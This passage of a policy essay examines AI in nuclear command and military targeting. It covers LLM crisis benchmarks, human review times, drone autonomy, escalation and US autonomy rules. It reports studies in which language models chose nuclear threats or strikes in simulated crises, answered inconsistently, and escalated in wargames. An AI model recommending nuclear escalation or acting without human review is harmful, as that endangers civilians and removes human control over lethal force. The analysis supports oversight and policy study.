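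*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found more restrained answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and other versions of Claude and Gemini. The researchers wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked each model to pick one of five responses. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

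Part of the gap between the studies comes from how they count. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, at 1.9 percent. Over 31 independent choices at that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be 45 percent. A model that rarely chooses nuclear use on a single question could still be dangerous over a long crisis.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real strategies.

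The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

An AI system whose answers vary this much would be a poor way to save time, because a careful staff would have to ask it the same question several times, compare the answers and explain the differences to a president who has three minutes.

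### Would leaders let AI decide?

Singer thinks studies like Payne's test something that governments won't do. In AI Frontiers, he argued that political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or to follow its advice when they disagree. Elected leaders who proposed handing over the decision would face public outrage. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power, and in China the authority to launch nuclear weapons rests with one person.

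Singer thinks armed forces also need AI less in nuclear war than in conventional war. Software is useful for finding thousands of moving targets, but nuclear weapons are mainly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a president would let a chatbot launch missiles. It is weaker when applied to early warning. Leaders who distrust a recommendation to retaliate can reject it, but they can't see for themselves whether missiles are coming. If software produced the warning, they would have to rely on the software or on someone who had checked the warning.

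Leaders might also want to give up some control to strengthen their nuclear threats. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argued in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make such threats more effective. Payne describes their earlier experiments, which suggested that a threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less power to back down. A weak government that feared a surprise attack might find that attractive, even if its leaders trusted their own judgement.

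Singer worries more about AI's indirect effects, such as arms races, misunderstandings and weapons that leave people less time to decide. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, also sees danger outside the nuclear command system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports. A mistake in the summary might then reach the president without anyone knowing AI had been involved, and in a crisis there would be no time to trace it.

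Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. For example, the United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. SIPRI warns that if one country used AI to help hack such a satellite during a conventional war, the other might respond as if its nuclear forces were under attack. In this way, AI could shorten the time for a nuclear decision even if neither side used it in nuclear command.

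### Plans and pledges

The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, and General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep AI subordinate to people. Higgins wants AI to support decisions without necessarily speeding them up. These aims are compatible if software speeds up the analysis and staff don't shorten the president's time to decide, but they conflict if commanders come to expect the president to answer faster too.

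Public sources make it hard to tell how far the plans have gone. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* stated that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems. It called on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

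According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on this principle. US law also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

These promises differ in what they cover. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States said they would keep human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording seems to include early warning, but Shanahan notes that the document doesn't mention AI. The American government also put similar words in a draft declaration on military AI but left them out of the final version. None of these promises guarantees the president any time to think, and most would still be kept if a person approved a launch after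 two minutes, based on a warning nobody had checked.

The nuclear states have been less willing to accept demands from others. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It called for human control and oversight until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan did not support it either.

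Four of the six nuclear states that voted against the resolution had already promised human control, so opposing it doesn't necessarily mean opposing human control. But the votes suggest that the opponents don't want other countries to set the terms. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons again called for human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

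The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries must turn the principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might be a rule that no warning reaches the president as a confirmed attack until two independent kinds of sensor agree. Another might be regular exercises in which the software raises a false alarm and officers have to find the mistake before the deadline.

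### Adding time without AI

A country could gain far more time by ending launch on warning than by speeding up its analysis. If the president didn't have to fire before the enemy's warheads landed, the 19 or three minutes in the table would no longer limit the decision. The president, or a successor, would know from the explosions that an attack was real, and could then take hours or days to decide how to respond. A false alarm would pass without a war.

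Waiting out an attack before retaliating depends on having weapons and leaders that survive it. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that has them could lose all its silos and still retaliate. The main argument against waiting is that an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it expected to destroy the silos without an immediate response. It might also hope to kill the president and cut off communication with the submarines. A country that gave up launch on warning would therefore need dependable ways to pass on authority and reach its crews after an attack.

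Smaller changes could help too. Higgins recommends stronger crisis communication between nuclear powers, so that a leader who receives a warning can call the other side while officers check it. Singer wants governments to regulate hypersonic weapons before worrying about an AI that launches missiles. Countries could also agree to keep missile submarines farther from each other's coasts. If that raised the flight time in the table from 14 minutes to 20, the president would have nine minutes instead of three, a gain of six minutes compared with two from faster analysis. But such an agreement would be hard to verify because submarines are designed to avoid detection.

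AI could make waiting to launch more dangerous. Shanahan warns that if AI let a country reliably track its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, those rivals would lose confidence that they could retaliate after an attack. A president who feared losing the submarines as well as the silos would be under more pressure to fire within minutes, even with a perfect warning system.

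## Would a force that keeps humans in the loop lose?

People also argue for taking humans out of conventional combat because they fear losing before anyone can respond. If one army waits for an officer to approve each attack and its enemy doesn't, the enemy may destroy the army's guns before the officer decides. How likely this is depends on how much of an operation's time is spent waiting for human decisions. That share is much larger when shooting down a missile than when moving an army across an ocean.

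### The case for removing people

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that AI will control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that a country that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. Lacey mostly assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, but thinks AI built specifically for war would be enough.

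In Lacey's scenario, software agents attack the enemy's networks and satellites within seconds, and millions of cheap drones follow. Some fly ahead to draw fire and report what hit them, and the next wave uses those reports to choose its targets. If a swarm of 10,000 drones loses 1,000 at the first of its ten targets, other software reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. No staff could follow thousands of such fights at once.

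Hill and Gerras, professors at the Army War College, add that delays compound. One late approval puts the next decision out of date too, because the other drones and guns in the operation have already moved on. *Beyond Belief* (Hill and Gerras, 2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would have let people watch the AI, but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene.

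The argument that a force with humans in the loop would lose has three premises: speed decides battles, machine judgement is good enough to act on without human review, and opponents will give up that review. If the machine is often wrong, a force without review just wastes its ammunition faster. If opponents also keep review, nobody has to give it up to survive.

### How much time review costs

The first premise is easier to test for one kind of combat at a time. How much faster a force becomes by dropping review depends on how long everything else takes:

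G = (M + H) ÷ M

H is the time people take to review the decision, M is the time all the other steps take, and G is how many times faster the force acts without that review. The times in the table are invented.

| Action | Other steps | Review | Speed without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting an infected computer | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | 301 times as fast |
| Shooting down a missile near a ship | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 times |
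| Attacking a truck with a drone already overhead | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 times |
| Bombing a known base | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 1.1 times |
| Shipping ammunition across an ocean | 20 days | 1 day | 1.05 times |

Acting twice as fast could decide a duel between two guns, but getting ammunition to port a day sooner will rarely change who wins a war. Officers can also review a bomber's target while the crew prepares the aircraft, so the review may add no delay.

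### Missile defence

The argument for automation has been right for decades when it comes to defending a ship at close range. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* reports that about 40 armed forces have used automated weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself. An operator switches on the automatic mode if too many missiles are coming.

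A missile detected 15 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. If four arrive together and an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator finishes judging the fourth ten seconds after it hits. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the Phalanx to show how shrinking reaction times threaten to make people in or on the loop a liability.

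But the Phalanx only fires at fast objects near one ship, and people usually switch it on after concluding that the ship is under attack. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how much harder the task becomes when an automatic mode covers a region full of friendly aircraft. Success at sea is therefore weak evidence that software could safely choose targets in a town.

### Cyber defence

Malicious software can spread between computers before anyone has read the first warning. If the number of infected computers doubles every minute, an intrusion that starts on one computer will have reached 1,024 by the end of a ten-minute review. Software that disconnects suspicious computers immediately would prevent most of those infections. Disconnecting a healthy computer by mistake usually does little harm, since a technician can reconnect it that afternoon, but it would be serious if the computer ran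 an air-defence radar during an attack.

This makes cyber defence one of the best candidates for action without approval, yet the US Army's cyber force still keeps people in the loop. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that it did so for "all work right now" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each AI agent has the same work role as a human staff member, and the AI teams check in with the human team daily. People watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised.

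Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. If people then spent two weeks checking the result, the job would take 16 days instead of about 180, or 11 times as fast. For analysis, a force can therefore review the work thoroughly and keep most of the time saved. The example doesn't cover a network under attack, when ten minutes may be too long to wait. The governance board could let an agent disconnect infected computers by itself but require approval before it attacks anyone else's.

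### Drone swarms and the war in Ukraine

Lacey reports that in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time. At that ratio, a million drones would need about 9,100 controllers, which a large army could find. But if all 110 drones reached their targets within the same ten minutes, the controller would have about five seconds to approve each attack.

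Jamming is another reason for autonomy. When a jammer cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone either finds the target by itself or misses. A force that insisted on human approval up to the last second would lose many drones this way, however fast its people could decide. It could avoid this by having a person choose the target before the link fails, as people do with homing missiles.

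Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, but the war has produced little published evidence about the speed of decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which wants enforceable legal limits on military AI, accepts that AI has worked on the more defined front lines of the war's later stages and credits it with helping exhausted forces deter Russian incursions. This suggests that AI helped by saving labour rather than by making decisions faster than the Russians could.

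A clear front line may also make it easier to tell soldiers from civilians, so the same software could do worse in a city. Researchers would have to compare similar units with and without human approval to learn whether requiring it makes them lose battles. By August 2026 the war had lasted four and a half years, and growing automation had not brought either side a quick victory.

### Campaigns that depend on supply

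An army can't keep launching millions of drones at a time, because it would run out. Ukraine makes eight million a year, according to Lacey, or about 22,000 a day. Two opening waves of three million drones each, roughly the scale of Lacey's scenario, would use up nine months of that production. After that, an army with Ukraine's factories could launch about 22,000 a day. If reviewers spent five minutes on each drone's target, about 76 people on duty at any time could check them all.

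Lacey thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions of drones a year. If an army launched 100 million a year, or about 274,000 a day, about 950 reviewers on duty would be enough on average. It would need more because attacks come in bursts, but an army that can launch that many drones can probably find a few thousand reviewers.

The war with Iran also suggests that faster targeting soon runs into other limits. Lacey writes that Maven made targeting five times as fast and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again, a 50-fold increase. Kane and Chaudhry write that the first day's tempo was more than double that of 2003. These are rough figures with different baselines. But if targeting really became 50 times as fast and the tempo rose by much less, something else probably limited the tempo, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or targets worth attacking. If so, approving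 each strike faster would not have removed that limit.

Lacey concedes that the opening battle may use up both sides' drones and missiles without either side winning, or that the loser may refuse to accept defeat. Ground troops would then have to take and hold territory. Lacey also wants humans to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war, but thinks forces should be able to defend themselves without waiting for that decision.

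The claim that human review loses wars therefore applies mainly to the first hours or days. Losing its satellites and air defences on the first day could still leave a country at a disadvantage for years. But an attacker chooses when to strike and can review many of its targets months ahead. The defender has much less time, so the case for automating defences is stronger than the case for automating a planned attack.

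### Is machine judgement good enough?

Hill and Gerras argue that people are poor decision-makers because they tire, forget things and become emotional. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, the best software's plans met the required standard twice as often as people's, which supports the argument for one kind of task.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the Army War College write that a human adds nothing to a human-computer chess team when it has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. They expect machines to take the lead in tactics for similar reasons, but want people to lead strategy, where moral questions and the terms for ending a war matter. Chess is a limited model even of tactics, though, because the computer can see the whole board and the opponent can't disguise any pieces.

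A force that drops human review can lose its advantage if the enemy learns to fool its software. In an invented example, one force attacks 100 trucks an hour without review and the other attacks 50 with it.

| | Right target, no decoys | Launchers hit per hour | Right target, with decoys | Launchers hit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 90% | 90 | 40% | 40 |
| With review | 98% | 49 | 95% | 47.5 |

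Without decoys, the faster force destroys almost twice as many launchers as the slower force, but it also hits ten other vehicles an hour instead of one. If decoys fool the software but not the reviewers, the faster force destroys fewer launchers than the slower force and wastes 60 attacks an hour.

Lacey expects AI to learn good judgement from the military's large store of recorded exercises, tests and simulations. These show how Americans think an enemy will fight, which may differ from how it actually fights. Lacey accepts that even AGI might collapse when it meets something outside its training data. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) went further and argued that AI can't reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation. Models have improved greatly since then, so the second premise may already hold for some tactical jobs. But a force would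 have to show that it holds for each job against an enemy trying to deceive it.

### Will opponents hold back?

Hill and Gerras give three reasons to think that Russia and China won't keep humans in the loop. Both have shrinking working-age populations, so machines could replace soldiers they can't recruit. Both governments may see their own armed forces as a threat, and machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them. And both fear the United States.

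The second reason could also lead to restraint. A ruler who doesn't trust generals to act alone may not trust software to do so either. Kania thought this was possible in China.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives more general reasons for caution. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over how a war escalates. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed countries to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they could survive an attack and strike back. Countries without that confidence may take more.

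The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this pattern. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Horowitz stresses there is too little evidence to test how AI affects nuclear stability.

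If Horowitz is right, a country's restraint depends partly on what its opponent does. A country that automates the search for its rival's missile launchers may frighten the rival into automating its response. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expected autonomous weapons to cause an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. Hill and Gerras also want arms control, but they think the United States must build such weapons first to have any influence over the terms.

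### Machines that react to each other

Automated systems can escalate even when each one follows a harmless rule. CNAS's *When ‘Killer Robots’ Declare War* (2015) describes a textbook on fly genetics that Amazon listed at more than $23.6 million in April 2011. Two sellers were using programs that each based its price on the other's. One charged slightly less than its competitor, and the other charged about 27 percent more. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, so people had weeks to step in, but nobody was watching.

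The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. US regulators later found that an investment fund had used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss within minutes. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

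The crash shows that programs can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, and that a very short pause may be enough to stop them. But two armies have no exchange above them that can halt both sides. The stock exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards, which nobody can do with a missile strike. War is safer in one respect, because drones and ships take time to arrive and people have a chance to notice what is happening. Cyberattacks may not allow that much time.

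*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame that tested the danger. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A wargame can reveal a way for a war to escalate that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that is, because its designers choose the situation and the players risk nothing.

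It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from speed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players for both sides of a border crisis between two nuclear powers and concluded that nobody knows the source of AI escalation. A pause would help if speed is the cause, but a model that escalates because of something it learned in training may make the same choice after the pause.

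Speed could also make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. According to Horowitz, leaders who fear a very rapid defeat may adopt launch on warning or allow lower-ranking commanders to fire nuclear weapons. They may also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement. But governments already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so a faster war would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. Horowitz has also warned, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can bring a force a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

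### An automated blockade

A government might deliberately take people out of the loop to make a threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz argue about nuclear weapons in War on the Rocks. The consequences of retaliating would not stop a computer from doing so unless its programmers had included them in its calculations.

The same reasoning could apply to a blockade. If President Kennedy had surrounded Cuba in 1962 with uncrewed ships programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed a line, Soviet leaders could not have hoped that an American captain would hesitate, so they might have turned their ships back sooner. But Kennedy in fact let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* through without a search, partly to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. The uncrewed ships would have fired on it unless someone had programmed an exception beforehand.

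The threat would also have worked only if Soviet leaders believed that nobody could call the ships off. They could not have confirmed this by observing the ships, because a ship looks the same whether a person or a program controls its guns. If they had thought that Kennedy could still intervene, they might have tried to cross the line, and the ships would have started a war that neither government wanted. The example does not show how often such a threat would fail.

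### A two-player game

A simple game shows why two armies might both drop review even if each would prefer that both keep it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each cell is army A's result and the second is army B's.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping review whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

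This version leaves out accidental escalation. To include it, subtract 3 from both armies' results wherever at least one of them drops review.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| **A drops review** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now if B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and only 1 by dropping it. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither army gains by dropping review alone. But if B drops review, A still does better by dropping it too, getting −1 instead of −2. The armies could both keep review or both drop it, depending on what each expects the other to do.

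If p is the chance that the other army keeps review and c is the expected cost of escalation, keeping review is the better choice when:

p > 1 ÷ c

If the expected loss from an accidental war is 3, A should keep review if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. If the expected loss is 1.5, the chance must be more than two in three. If it is 1 or less, A never does better by keeping review. The expected loss is the probability of an accidental war multiplied by the damage it would do. A war with damage of 30 and a probability of 10 percent gives the 3 used here, but at 2 percent the expected loss is only 0.6 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Leaders who think accidents are very unlikely will therefore see little reason to keep review.

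The result also changes if escalation happens only when two automated forces react to each other, as the trading programs did in 2010. Only the bottom-right cell of the first table would then fall, to −1, −1. Each army would do best to drop review if its rival kept it, and to keep review if its rival had dropped it. So each would want to drop review first and make sure its rival knew, which is the logic of the automated blockade.

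All three versions assume that an army gains an advantage if it drops human review while its opponent keeps it. That is plausible for drone swarms, but much less so for a bombing campaign in which officers can check targets while crews load the aircraft. For a gun that protects a ship from missiles, automation may be worth having whatever the other side does.

### Commanding by intent

An army can act fast and still keep some human judgement if people make more of the decisions in advance. Many Western armies already work this way with human soldiers through mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army. Commanders explain what they want to achieve, how much risk they accept and what troops must not do. Subordinates then decide the details without asking permission.

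*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to machines. It argues that meaningful human control assumes close management of machines with little autonomy, an assumption that becomes limiting as robots get more capable. A commander would set the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and the machines would act within them.

An officer in the brigade looking for rocket launchers might spend two hours one morning setting limits for its armed drones. The drones may attack only vehicles that they have seen fire a rocket in the past ten minutes, inside a marked area and at least 300 metres from any house. They may attack at most six times, and their permission ends at sunset. The drones could then react in seconds, and the officer would have had two hours to think instead of the few minutes before a launcher drives away.

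Under these limits, the brigade would have to leave some real targets alone. It could not attack the truck under the trees at the edge of the village, even if the truck was a launcher. An enemy who worked out the 300-metre rule could park every launcher beside a house. Lacey would say that an opponent without such limits will win, but the outcome depends on how many important targets the limits protect, not on how fast people think.

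The main weakness is that the commander must foresee the situation when setting the limits. A launcher might fire and drive off, and a bus full of refugees might then stop beside it in an open field. The drone would attack because the launcher has just fired, is inside the marked area and is not near a house. A soldier would probably see that the commander had not intended an attack in this case. The fund that sold its futures contracts in 2010 had a similar problem, because its program had a rule about trading volume but none about price.

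More rules help only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, describes a commander's intent as "clear and concise". Such an intent works for people because they share training, experience and trust with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues found that machines can meet some principles of mission command only in certain contexts.

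Lacey expects the intent for an AI system to run to tens of thousands of pages, because it must spell out even the moral limits that human officers would understand without being told. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 83 eight-hour days to read 20,000 pages. Lacey also expects AI to help write the plan and staff to update it constantly, so the commander might approve a document that nobody had read in full. That approval would mean no more than a 20-second check of a single target.

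Commanders could find some of the gaps by testing. An article in War on the Rocks recommends building trust in AI agents by observing how the agents perform when cut off from command. The brigade could stage a rocket launch on a training range, drive a bus into the scene and see whether the drones hold fire. This would reveal only the problems the testers thought to include. The article also argues that commanders must take responsibility for every authority and risk, since a machine can't be held accountable for what it does.

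The drones could also be programmed to hold fire and call an officer whenever they detect something the limits don't cover. If the officer doesn't answer, the launcher escapes. That may be acceptable near a village, but a ship's defences can't wait for an answer when a missile is 50 seconds away.

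## What rules could protect time for human judgement?

Limits like the ones the officer set for the brigade's drones protect people only if commanders choose to set them. A rule could require commanders to do so. The United States has a policy on human judgement in the use of weapons, and the law of armed conflict requires commanders to take precautions before an attack, but neither sets a minimum time for a person to think.

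### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that can select targets. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term". The appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of one weapon. Human judgement means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that the weapon may then operate without a human in the loop.

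An officer who spends an hour deciding whether to release armed drones over a district could therefore satisfy the directive, even if nobody looks at a target before a drone hits it. An officer who approves each truck as a target after two seconds might satisfy it too. The first officer probably exercises better judgement, and it is good that the flexible wording allows this approach. But the wording gives an inspector no basis for ruling that two seconds is too short.

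The directive treats time mainly as a limit on the weapon. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. The directive also loosens one safeguard to allow for time pressure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this approval if an operator supervises them and they engage objects, not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an "urgent military need", though the department must now notify Congress of each waiver.

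The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it appears to leave out decision-support software such as Maven, which ranks targets but doesn't fire weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The department would then have to test and review it as one, although the word "appropriate" would be as vague as before.

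### Changes in 2026

In the White House memorandum of 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The version on the department's website took effect in January 2023. There may be a newer one that hasn't been published, because the law requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days but doesn't require him to tell the public. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

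A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could weaken the tests that prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that countries hosting American forces might close their bases or airspace after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one by fooling a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

An annual review is slow compared with the pace at which models change, but under the directive some changes to a weapon also trigger further checks. If new algorithms take an approved autonomous weapon outside the scope of its approval, it needs another senior review. Changes caused by machine learning also require new tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. An army that replaced the model in a weapon every month, in the spirit of the 30-day rule, would have to test the weapon monthly too.

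In April the department also approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents that Bloomberg saw and Amoussou (2026) describes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*.

Congress has meanwhile considered putting the directive's main phrase into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A future secretary acting alone could not then delete the phrase. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve.

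The House version covers the software that the directive seems to miss. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or shapes plans for using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Officials could choose to include staffing levels or review times in those guidelines.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

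The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the ordinary law of armed conflict applies to AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions, including checking that the target is what they think it is.

People have to make these judgements and answer for them. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warned that someone who attacks based solely on a program's output becomes a "human rubber stamp". Anyone deciding whether to attack should consider all the information reasonably available, including the output.

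What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew with a missile 50 seconds away can check very little, while an analyst reviewing a building can usually look at a newer photograph. The law therefore restricts commanders much more when time scarcity is induced than when it is inherent, because a commander can't easily argue that a check was impossible when only their own order to hurry prevented it.

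Amoroso and colleagues apply the law in this way to Gaza. They accept that producing targets faster is not illegal by itself, but conclude that the reported 20-second reviews breached the duty to take precautions. Their conclusion depends on accounts of those reviews, which are disputed.

A standard like "feasible" suits widely different situations. But people usually have to apply it long after the attack, using records that may not show how long anyone spent reviewing the decision. A fixed minimum review time would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

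### The five-second floor

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. This minimum would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. Commanders could require longer waits, for example where many civilians live nearby.

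Systems that shoot down incoming munitions would be exempt. Viteznik's examples include Trophy, which protects a vehicle from rockets within milliseconds, and C-RAM. Commanders could also waive the floor when operations required it.

Viteznik bases the number five on several kinds of evidence. In studies of automated cars, drivers who took back control needed about three seconds for even minimal awareness, and their awareness kept improving until about seven. The upper bound comes from research on combat identification, in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. Viteznik also cites the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 as an example of a decision made in too little time.

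The driving studies support a minimum review time, but they don't clearly support setting it at five seconds. In the traffic-video experiment described earlier, people's judgement of speed kept improving up to 20 seconds. The ten-second finding concerns old data, which isn't a problem for an operator whose screen keeps updating during the wait, so it is little evidence of how long a review can safely last.

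The Tornado is a poor example, partly because the air-defence crew had about a minute. The floor also would not have applied, because the crew's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and defences against incoming missiles are exempt. If the exemption depends on the machine's own classification, it removes the delay when the machine mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

### What a person can do in five seconds

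Viteznik opens with a naval officer whose screen shows a fast attack boat with a confidence score of 94 percent. She has no time to ask what might account for the other 6 percent, whether the radio signal really comes from the boat in the picture, or whether the software had learned from images of that kind of hull at that angle.

Five more seconds would let her reread the score and look at the picture, and she might notice that the boat is flying a fishing company's flag. She still could not answer any of the three questions. She would need another sensor for the one about the signal and someone who knows the software for the one about the training data. Five seconds is enough for perception and perhaps the beginning of comprehension. Viteznik claims little more, writing that at five seconds "minimal judgment and awareness become possible".

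Amoroso and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a short pause leads to independent thought. They draw on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis. Under a tight deadline and a heavy mental load, people tend to accept the fast answer. People also stay close to the first answer they see, an effect known as anchoring. An officer who spends five seconds looking at "94 percent" starts from the machine's conclusion.

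The order of events may therefore matter as much as the delay. The officer could examine the evidence and record an answer before seeing the recommendation. The aircraft-identification experiments used this order but didn't compare it with the reverse, so they don't show how much it helps.

The floor would still rule out attacks at the instant a recommendation appears and give an operator a chance to cancel an obvious mistake. Five seconds adds only about 8 percent to a drone attack that takes a minute, and makes no practical difference to a bomber's five-hour mission. But the delay could be fatal in a duel between two guns, so Viteznik allows waivers.

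### Limits on volume

A minimum delay doesn't limit how many decisions a person makes. An operator who spent exactly five seconds on each target could approve:

3,600 ÷ 5 = 720 targets an hour

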